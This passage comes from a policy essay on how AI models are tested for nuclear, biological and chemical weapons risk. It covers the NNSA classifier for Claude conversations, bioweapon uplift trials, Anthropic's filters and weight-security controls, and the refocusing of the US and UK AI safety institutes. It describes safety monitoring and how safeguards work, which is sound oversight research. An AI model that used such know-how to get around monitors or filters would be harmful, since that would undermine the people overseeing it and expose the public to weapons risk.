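The indicator list let the NNSA share some of the practical benefit of its secret knowledge without revealing the knowledge itself. Anthropic had a duty to protect its users' data, so it used artificial prompts instead of real conversations to show the agency how the classifier behaved.

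### The published test figures

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly overall. These figures come from preliminary testing on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed weapons query. These misses were 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so weapons queries made up about 73 per cent of the test (0.038 ÷ 0.052). In a set of 300, that would mean roughly 220 weapons queries, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 benign prompts.

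Eighty benign conversations is a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of benign conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of making no errors on 80 of them. Real traffic also has a very different mix of conversations from the test. Suppose one nuclear conversation in a thousand is worrying, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so about nine flags in ten would be false. Those two rates are invented, but the example shows why a test made up mostly of weapons queries is a poor guide to performance on real users.

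Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was there. Their prompts are probably a better test than the artificial ones, but Anthropic did not report how many they tried or how many the classifier caught.

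All of these figures measure how well the filter reproduces labels that the NNSA agreed with, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons or whether its answers would help anyone. The red-teaming addressed those questions, but Anthropic did not disclose the findings. Its account of the classifier also omits the indicators, the test prompts, the share of traffic monitored and the number of real conversations flagged. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so its competitors may know more about the work than the public does.

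### The October 2024 memorandum and TRAINS

Six months after the Anthropic pilot began, the White House (2024) issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which divided the testing of frontier models among federal agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body later renamed CAISI, the main point of contact for companies, but explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's testing.

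| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA |
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center |
| Biological and chemical | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to write a plan within 210 days; Energy to start a pilot project within 270 |

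Companies took part voluntarily in both classified and unclassified tests. The NNSA would not need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download one. The memorandum provided for moving such models into the agency's facilities.

The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The Energy Department had 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly and systematically, including with Restricted Data. It then had to finish an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it. The White House wanted the model tested as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable. The second kind of test matters because an adversary who stole or downloaded a model could also retrain it.

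Each year the department would send the president an assessment through the national security adviser. It would summarize the results for each model, judge whether the testing tools were good enough, and recommend any corrective action, which could include steps to prevent unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data. The drafters had apparently considered that a commercial chatbot might produce such data. The nuclear provisions did not call for a public version of the assessment.

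For biology and chemistry, the White House also required agencies planning classified tests of AI models to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for offensive weapons development. The United States has signed treaties banning both biological and chemical weapons. A secret programme that studies how AI could help make them might look like a violation, and its secrecy would make that suspicion harder to dispel.

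On 20 November 2024 the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate the agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members: the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy (with ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They would jointly develop tests and carry out red-teaming. Their remit was wider than weapons of mass destruction from the start, covering cyber risks, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities" as well as CBRN risks.

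Under securitization theory, the secrecy of the nuclear tests would not count as an extraordinary measure. Congress had made nuclear weapons information secret decades earlier, so officials needed no new power to withhold what they learned about Claude, and publishing some of it might have been a crime. The memorandum's order that agencies prepare classified biological and chemical tests was more of a departure, because no comparable law supported it.

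### What remains in force in late 2026

NSM-25 outlasted Biden's executive order by more than a year, until Trump rescinded it in June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticized the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers, but did not criticize its provisions on nuclear testing.

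The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. Its public text does not assign anyone to test commercial models for nuclear risk. The closest provision directs the Energy Department and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology, and these partnerships may include joint red-teaming. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could assign the nuclear testing. The public therefore can't tell whether any agency is responsible for it, whereas NSM-25 named the agency publicly even though the results were secret.

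The NNSA's work on Claude had started without NSM-25, so the end of the memorandum need not have ended it. A more direct threat came in February 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI. At the time, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is not publicly clear whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude or, if it did, whether it has since resumed. The order did not necessarily cover testing Claude for danger, but the tests depended on the government and Anthropic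 working together.

TRAINS survived the change of president and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. That month CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had already renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations and notes that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, but NIST does not mention nuclear tests. The NSA, which is also responsible for a classified cyber benchmark, has a key role in the government's newer voluntary testing programme. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency's deputy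 director did not name the participating companies.

Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have put its models through the NNSA's nuclear risk tests. OpenAI comes closest, with its reasoning models running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos by August 2025 (NNSA, 2025), but the laboratory wanted them for its own research. In describing its partnership with the national laboratories, OpenAI offered safety advice from staff with security clearances and said it expected wider work on CBRN risks to follow. Such work may also be getting easier in practice, since the NNSA has set up a cloud system with Amazon for data up to the Secret and Restricted Data level (NNSA, 2026).

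### Do language models add much to nuclear proliferation?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon as "security theater". *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the AI Now Institute's summary of an article by Gault (2025), presents Khlaaf's argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

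One reply to Khlaaf's premise comes from the born-secret rule, which assumes that people can work out nuclear secrets without being told them. Morland pieced together his article in this way, and a model trained on much of the open physics literature might be good at it too. The premise also fitted the models of 2024 better than it fits current ones, which can work through technical problems whose answers they were not given. Even if the premise is right, only someone with a clearance can confirm it, because an uncleared company does not know what the secrets are and so cannot tell whether its model can produce them.

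The objection that knowledge is not the main obstacle is harder to answer. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only open sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory thought credible. But building a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants, a lot of money and years of work that intelligence agencies are watching for. A chatbot can't supply any of that, so it would probably give almost no help to a terrorist group without the material.

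A state that already has enrichment plants could still save time by using an AI model, and a radiological device does not need weapons-grade material. Given the stakes, a modest testing programme seems worth having even if the danger is remote. But the case for testing is much stronger than the case for alarm, and little of this reasoning applies to the other weapons in "CBRN".

### What the public has to take on trust

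The NNSA could ask Claude questions that nobody at Anthropic could legally have written, and could tell which answers were right. This made the testing valuable whatever it found. Even a finding that the models contained no dangerous information would be far more credible from people who know the secrets than from the company selling the product.

However, outsiders cannot check the conclusion or find out what followed from it. The tests cannot have delayed the first model, Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic released it in March 2024, a month before they began. The work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also seems to have come after its release. The NNSA's findings shaped the indicator list and may have affected later models, but Anthropic's account describes no case in which they changed or delayed a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues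 that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence. To accept the nuclear test results, the public currently has to place that kind of faith in the NNSA and in Anthropic, which sells the model.

Some of this secrecy looks avoidable. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI). Scale kept the test data private so that models could not learn it, but reported results for about 30 models. They got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Even when they recognized a question as potentially dual-use, they answered it in most cases. The NNSA could likewise keep its questions secret and publish which models it tested, when it tested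 them, and a coarse grade for each.

The main argument against publishing grades is that an attacker would learn from a bad one which model to use. Withholding only the bad grades would not help, because people would soon learn to read a missing grade as a bad one. The agency could delay every grade to give the developer time to fix any problem, but that would not work for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. It could also let cleared outsiders, such as congressional staff, inspect the full results and say publicly whether they agree with the agency's conclusions.

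Officials could make the same argument about biological or cyber tests, since knowing that a model failed a test is useful to an attacker in any field. The argument from Restricted Data, which explains why the NNSA has to write the questions and mark the answers, applies only to nuclear information. Most of what a model might reveal about pathogens is already in scientific journals, and a company can hire people to read those without a security clearance.

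## Bioweapons evidence and the safeguards it justified

Because so much of biology is public, researchers outside government have been able to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Their results matter little to Wæver's theory but a great deal to Floyd's, which requires a real threat. They are also relevant to Amodei's 2023 forecast that models might supply all the missing steps by some point between July 2025 and July 2026.

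### Planning on paper, 2024

An early controlled test came from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams of experts to play terrorists planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet and others also had a language model, according to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). RAND found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

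OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to internet access. Each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

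Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI admits that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects. RAND's sample was smaller, with 15 groups by Walsh's (2024) count. Walsh warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either study as conclusive. Biden's order had already included help with CBRN weapons in a legal definition three months before either study came out.

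### Test scores that beat the experts'

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the leading model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. The experts averaged about 22 per cent, which probably understates what a virologist can work out in normal conditions, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague.

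Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use the biological information available from language models. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biology worked through eight sets of problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to about 17 per cent with language models, an increase of about 3.4 times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices without a model scored 5 per cent, close to the one-in-16 chance of judging four statements correctly by tossing a coin. Novices with models scored 28 per cent, above the experts.

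Models working alone usually beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the models' best performance. On one long virology task, novices with a model had no advantage, scoring 53 per cent against 58 per cent for those without one. Everyone doing that task had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it would otherwise have been the hard part. The result is weak evidence, because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to answer, but it suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from quicker searching.

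### Novices in a real laboratory

Participants in those studies did not have to make anything. By contrast, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The only instruction participants received was safety rules and a short course on using language models.

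The participants worked on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent of that group), as did five without (6.6 per cent).

The other results are more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the model group reached that step. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance)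 to 2.62.

Both sides can cite this trial. Sceptics can point out that it found no clear evidence that the models helped anyone finish. But only nine people finished, whereas Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its results make a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues also caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

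### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

Experts write test questions in technical language and pick out the relevant facts. A novice in the lab has to notice a problem, describe it, and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and their users requested the right materials about as often as the other group did. Some skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample sterile.

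Another reason is arithmetical, since a test scores each answer separately, but an experiment fails if any stage fails. Someone with a 70 per cent chance at each of five stages would complete all five only 17 per cent of the time. Raising the chance at each stage to 80 per cent would nearly double that figure, to 33 per cent, so the arithmetic is only partly reassuring. These numbers are invented, but Hong and colleagues seem to have found roughly this pattern of small gains at many steps.

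The November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*, written by the model's developer, describes the virology test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4 before either of the 2026 studies existed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments, requires specific protections once a model reaches a "capability threshold", a specified dangerous ability. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons.

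Anthropic had run its own uplift trial, which compared novices' performance on a bioweapons task using Opus 4 and using other tools. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that biosecurity experts graded the results and that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search or earlier models. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for samples as small as eight to ten people. Some of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

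In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said that given this evidence, it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not determined whether the model had done so. It applied the stricter protections as a precaution and continued testing.

The way the tests work supports this reasoning. If a model gets easy virology questions wrong, testers can conclude that it would be little use to an attacker. They learn much less from correct answers, because people with good answers may still fail in the laboratory. Finding out whether the model helps people there would take something like the trial by Hong and colleagues, which began in June 2025 and reported in February 2026. While waiting for such a trial, Anthropic would have had to hold Opus 4 back for most of a year or sell it without the extra protections.

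Suppose a developer in this position can spend C on safeguards that would prevent harm worth H if the model turned out to be dangerous. The safeguards are worth having when the probability of danger is greater than C divided by H. If the harm prevented is a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1 per cent justifies them.

The problem with this rule is that it doesn't limit how harsh the measures can be. A pandemic could kill millions of people, so H can be made large enough to justify almost anything on almost no evidence, including measures far harsher than a filter. The rule needs a separate limit on the measures themselves. Anthropic's imposed a fairly small burden and were easy to reverse. The model stayed on sale, and the company reserved the right to drop the protections if they proved unnecessary. A secrecy law or a ban would be much harder to undo.

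Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, support acting early. They recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin for uncertainty and comparing each model with a suitable base case to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. The comparison matters as much as the margin, because "we cannot rule it out" is true of most things and doesn't show that a model adds substantial risk.

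### Filters for biology and locks on the weights

The threshold covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the new filters at first dealt only with biological ones. Like the nuclear classifier, the filters run alongside Claude, and they can block responses containing a narrow class of harmful information. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. The filters were mainly meant to stop the long, repeated exchanges an attacker would need, not to keep single, widely available facts from users.

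Anthropic supplemented the filters with slower monitoring, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and a process for fixing those weaknesses within days or weeks. It also exempted some vetted organizations from parts of the filtering, because legitimate biologists ask many of the questions an attacker would.

Filters are useless if someone steals the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and runs it elsewhere. Anthropic therefore added more than 100 security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit would make them slow to copy out and give security staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

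Anthropic did not design this standard to stop state-sponsored hackers who specifically target the company. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to what such groups could already do. Anthropic also concedes in the standard that passing the required tests may be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards. The protections therefore do nothing about a comparable open-weight model from another developer.

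The filters mostly burden biologists and students. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of a 2026 model, Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions got users passed to the weaker Opus 4.8. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI proposes trusted access for qualified defenders. Such arrangements suit large institutions better than researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

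None of this was procedurally extraordinary, since a company may restrict its own product and Anthropic needed no audience beyond its own management. This fits risk-based securitization. The drawback is that the company also decides for itself when a threshold has been crossed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against practices drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used terms like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

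Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also point out that these policies are gaining legal force. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### Developers' judgements in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had taken a firmer position than "could not rule out." It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could in effect replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

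Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 assumption that the most capable attackers had little to gain, unless the company's security has improved as fast as its models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty", and limited direct access to vetted users.

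The evidence behind these verdicts is mixed. In one trial, participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario with help from the earlier Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that expert graders judged no plan to be both greatly helped by the model and credible to carry out. The model tended to over-engineer and had trouble telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers asked for new tests of the higher threshold, more trials with people, and risk assessments by someone other than Anthropic. The most recent automated test of that threshold they knew of was from May.

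Other developers and governments have faced the same problem. OpenAI has since announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a new model, so this wording has already spread beyond biology. Los Alamos National Laboratory began working with OpenAI in 2024 because earlier studies had covered only written tasks. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes people at the laboratory asking GPT-4o for help with standard laboratory work. The chemistry benchmark that CAISI helped develop in 2026 went back to written questions, which are much cheaper to run on 30 models.

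### Skill, materials and published information

Sceptics think that knowledge was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Their best historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists and its own laboratories, which spent years on biological weapons in the 1990s without killing anyone with them. It killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with nerve gas instead. The laboratory trial partly supports the sceptics, since most novices failed whatever help they had. But more than half the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. The need for hands-on skill may therefore protect us less at some stages than the sceptics assume.

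An attacker also needs equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues supplied both, so their trial cannot show how much of a barrier they are. If they are the main barrier, the DNA screening in Biden's order would do more good than filtering chatbots.

Some of the relevant information is already in print. OpenAI's researchers noticed in 2024 that study participants found detailed papers on dangerous pathogens more easily than expected. In November 2026, auditors at the Government Accountability Office reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that they had obtained feasible plans for non-biological attacks from four popular chatbots within hours, although the information was not new.

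Those who favour precaution reply that evidence may come too late. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting to see whether an attack happens before choosing safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) says that waiting for definitive evidence "may itself carry risks", and suggests asking of any proposal whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time. Evidence in biology has a poor record of doing so, as the best trial so far covered models that their makers had already replaced by the time it appeared.

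Much of this argument is about novices, who may not be the group to worry about most. The sceptics' point about hands-on skill does not apply to people who already have it. In OpenAI's 2024 study the experts gained more than the students, and Anthropic's strongest warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was an army scientist. There are far fewer such people than novices, and hardly any of them want to kill anyone. The danger of giving them a better model depends largely on their intentions, which no test of the model can measure.

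Amodei's forecast therefore looks partly right. Anthropic now judges that its models can meaningfully help a beginner make a known weapon, roughly on his schedule, but nobody has publicly shown a beginner completing the laboratory work because of a model's help. The public case is much stronger than any that could have been made in 2023, but it still doesn't fully meet Floyd's condition. A company can filter its own product without meeting that condition, but a government that wants secrecy or emergency powers does need to meet it. "Could not rule out" is a weak basis for those measures.

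## How the US and UK AI safety institutes became security bodies

Anthropic decided for itself when Claude had become dangerous enough to need stronger protections. A public testing body can give governments a second opinion independent of the seller. Britain and the United States each founded such a body, called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. By June 2025 both governments had dropped "safety" from the name. The British body is now the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has since changed its name again. Neither can block a model, and companies give both of them access voluntarily.

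### The mandates before and after

In the British founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They planned early tests in four areas:

- misuse, including hacking, weapons and large-scale disinformation;
- harm to society, including loss of privacy, biased output and systemic discrimination;
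- weaknesses in the safeguards that companies put on their models;
- loss of human control over AI.

They wrote that both safety and security were in scope, and that only governments could run tests requiring very sensitive knowledge. Security work was therefore included from the start, along with much other work.

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The accompanying government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle promised its work "won't change".

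Both statements could be true only if the institute had done little work on bias, and there is some evidence for that. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and safeguards. Kyle went further in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is wrong as a description of the founding mandate, which explicitly mentioned discrimination. But the mandate had never included freedom of speech. Kyle may have been thinking of disinformation, since official work on it often attracts complaints of censorship.

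Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said other teams in his department were handling bias, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding scheme. He kept loss of control in the remit, arguing that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on how AI might influence people's views and on making society more resilient, so part of the original social agenda survived under other headings.

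The American institute began with a more general purpose. Its strategic vision, which NIST announced in May 2024, was to "advance the science of AI safety", on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety. Its remit covered risks to individual rights as well as to national security and public safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced this remit on 3 June 2025. He said the institute, renamed CAISI, would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would also assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, track international competition, and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

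| Harms | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | Fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime | Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems |
| Dropped or no longer listed | Bias and discrimination | Risks to individual rights |

Lutnick did not mention loss of control, though his phrase "such as" did not exclude it. He also left out nuclear weapons, which had never been the institute's job.

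In the same statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", yet he gave the renamed body a mandate based largely on national security. The two positions are consistent if he was objecting to rules for American companies and not to the testing of their products, which remained voluntary.

### Weapons, China or a change of party?

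One explanation for the changes, which fits the American case well, is that a focus on weapons gave each body a reason to exist that a government hostile to "AI safety" could accept. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order when the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving. Fortune (2025) reported fears that job cuts would cripple the institute. That same February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Yet in June Lutnick kept the institute, left it inside NIST, and confirmed the biological, chemical and cyber testing that Biden's officials had assigned to it in 2024.

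Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's list of duties supports both readings, because he kept the old tests and added commercial and diplomatic work.

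The weapons explanation predicts that the institute would survive, but it may have survived for another reason. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, and companies would probably have wanted such a contact even if nobody had raised concerns about pathogens.

The explanation needs adjusting for Britain, because the Labour government was not hostile to AI safety and had not threatened to close the institute. Kyle wanted to promote AI for economic growth, and he told Parliament that growth depended on dealing with the risks. A security mandate let him fund tests of dangerous models while encouraging people to use AI. On the day he renamed the institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services.

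Competition with China is a rival explanation. It accounts for much of what Lutnick added, but not for why CAISI should keep checking whether American models help people make biological weapons. CAISI went on to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a June 2026 letter defending CAISI's work, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued that more CAISI research would strengthen America's "AI competitive ecosystem". In Britain, Kyle wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from". But most of the new work he announced concerned crime at home.

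A change of party explains the timing in Washington but not in London. Conservative ministers had included discrimination in the British institute's mandate, and Kyle, a Labour minister, removed it seven months after his party came to power. A wish to stay close to the Trump administration seems a more plausible explanation for the British change. UKAuthority noted that the renaming came after Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a new international agreement on AI. That evidence is only circumstantial, and Kyle did not cite relations with Washington as a reason.

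Both governments kept working on chemical, biological and cyber risks, although they disagreed about much else. The weapons explanation therefore best explains which work survived. Party politics and competition with China better explain the timing of the American change and what Lutnick added.

Neither government needed an extraordinary measure to make the change. No statute had established either institute, so a minister could rewrite its purpose in a press release. In Britain, security professionals also became more involved in routine work, as Bigo's account would predict. Kyle's plans included work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 the institute appointed Adam Beaumont as interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The AI Now Institute objected that the defence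 partnership pointed towards the security services using frontier AI, which could itself endanger national security because the models are vulnerable to attack.

### Budgets and staff

Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS suggests that a security label can free up money, and the British institute is well funded. It grew out of a taskforce for which the government had announced a total of £100 million in 2023. By June 2026 the institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. It also had priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

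The new name probably does not explain the size of this budget, though it may have helped to protect it. In November 2023 ministers had already promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The money most clearly tied to the security mandate is a £5 million research fund, which the UK government launched three weeks after the renaming.

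The American body has far less funding. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the spending law for 2024, under President Biden. In November 2026 its allocation was still $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in mid-2026, puts the year's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

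This difference explains why ABC News says the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. At $1.33 to the pound, the British budget of £66 million is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million. Transformer also says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If it was counting technical staff, CAISI would have had about 30 of them.

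CAISI, the American body, did not get more regular funding with its new mandate, and inflation has reduced the value of that funding. Biodefence research got much more money after the anthrax letters, but in that case Congress itself had accepted the security claim. The officials who accepted a security role for CAISI could rename it but could not increase its appropriation. Members of the House science committee tried to authorize more money in June 2026, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. A draft bill would have authorized $100 million.

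### CAISI through 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House did so after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account, in which the department picked someone else before Burns had finished the formalities of joining. An official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

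The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May he announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of leading developers working with CAISI to five. The agreements give CAISI substantial access for a small body with no legal power to demand it. CAISI can test models before and after release and carry out joint research, and NIST reported that CAISI had already evaluated some advanced models that were still unreleased.

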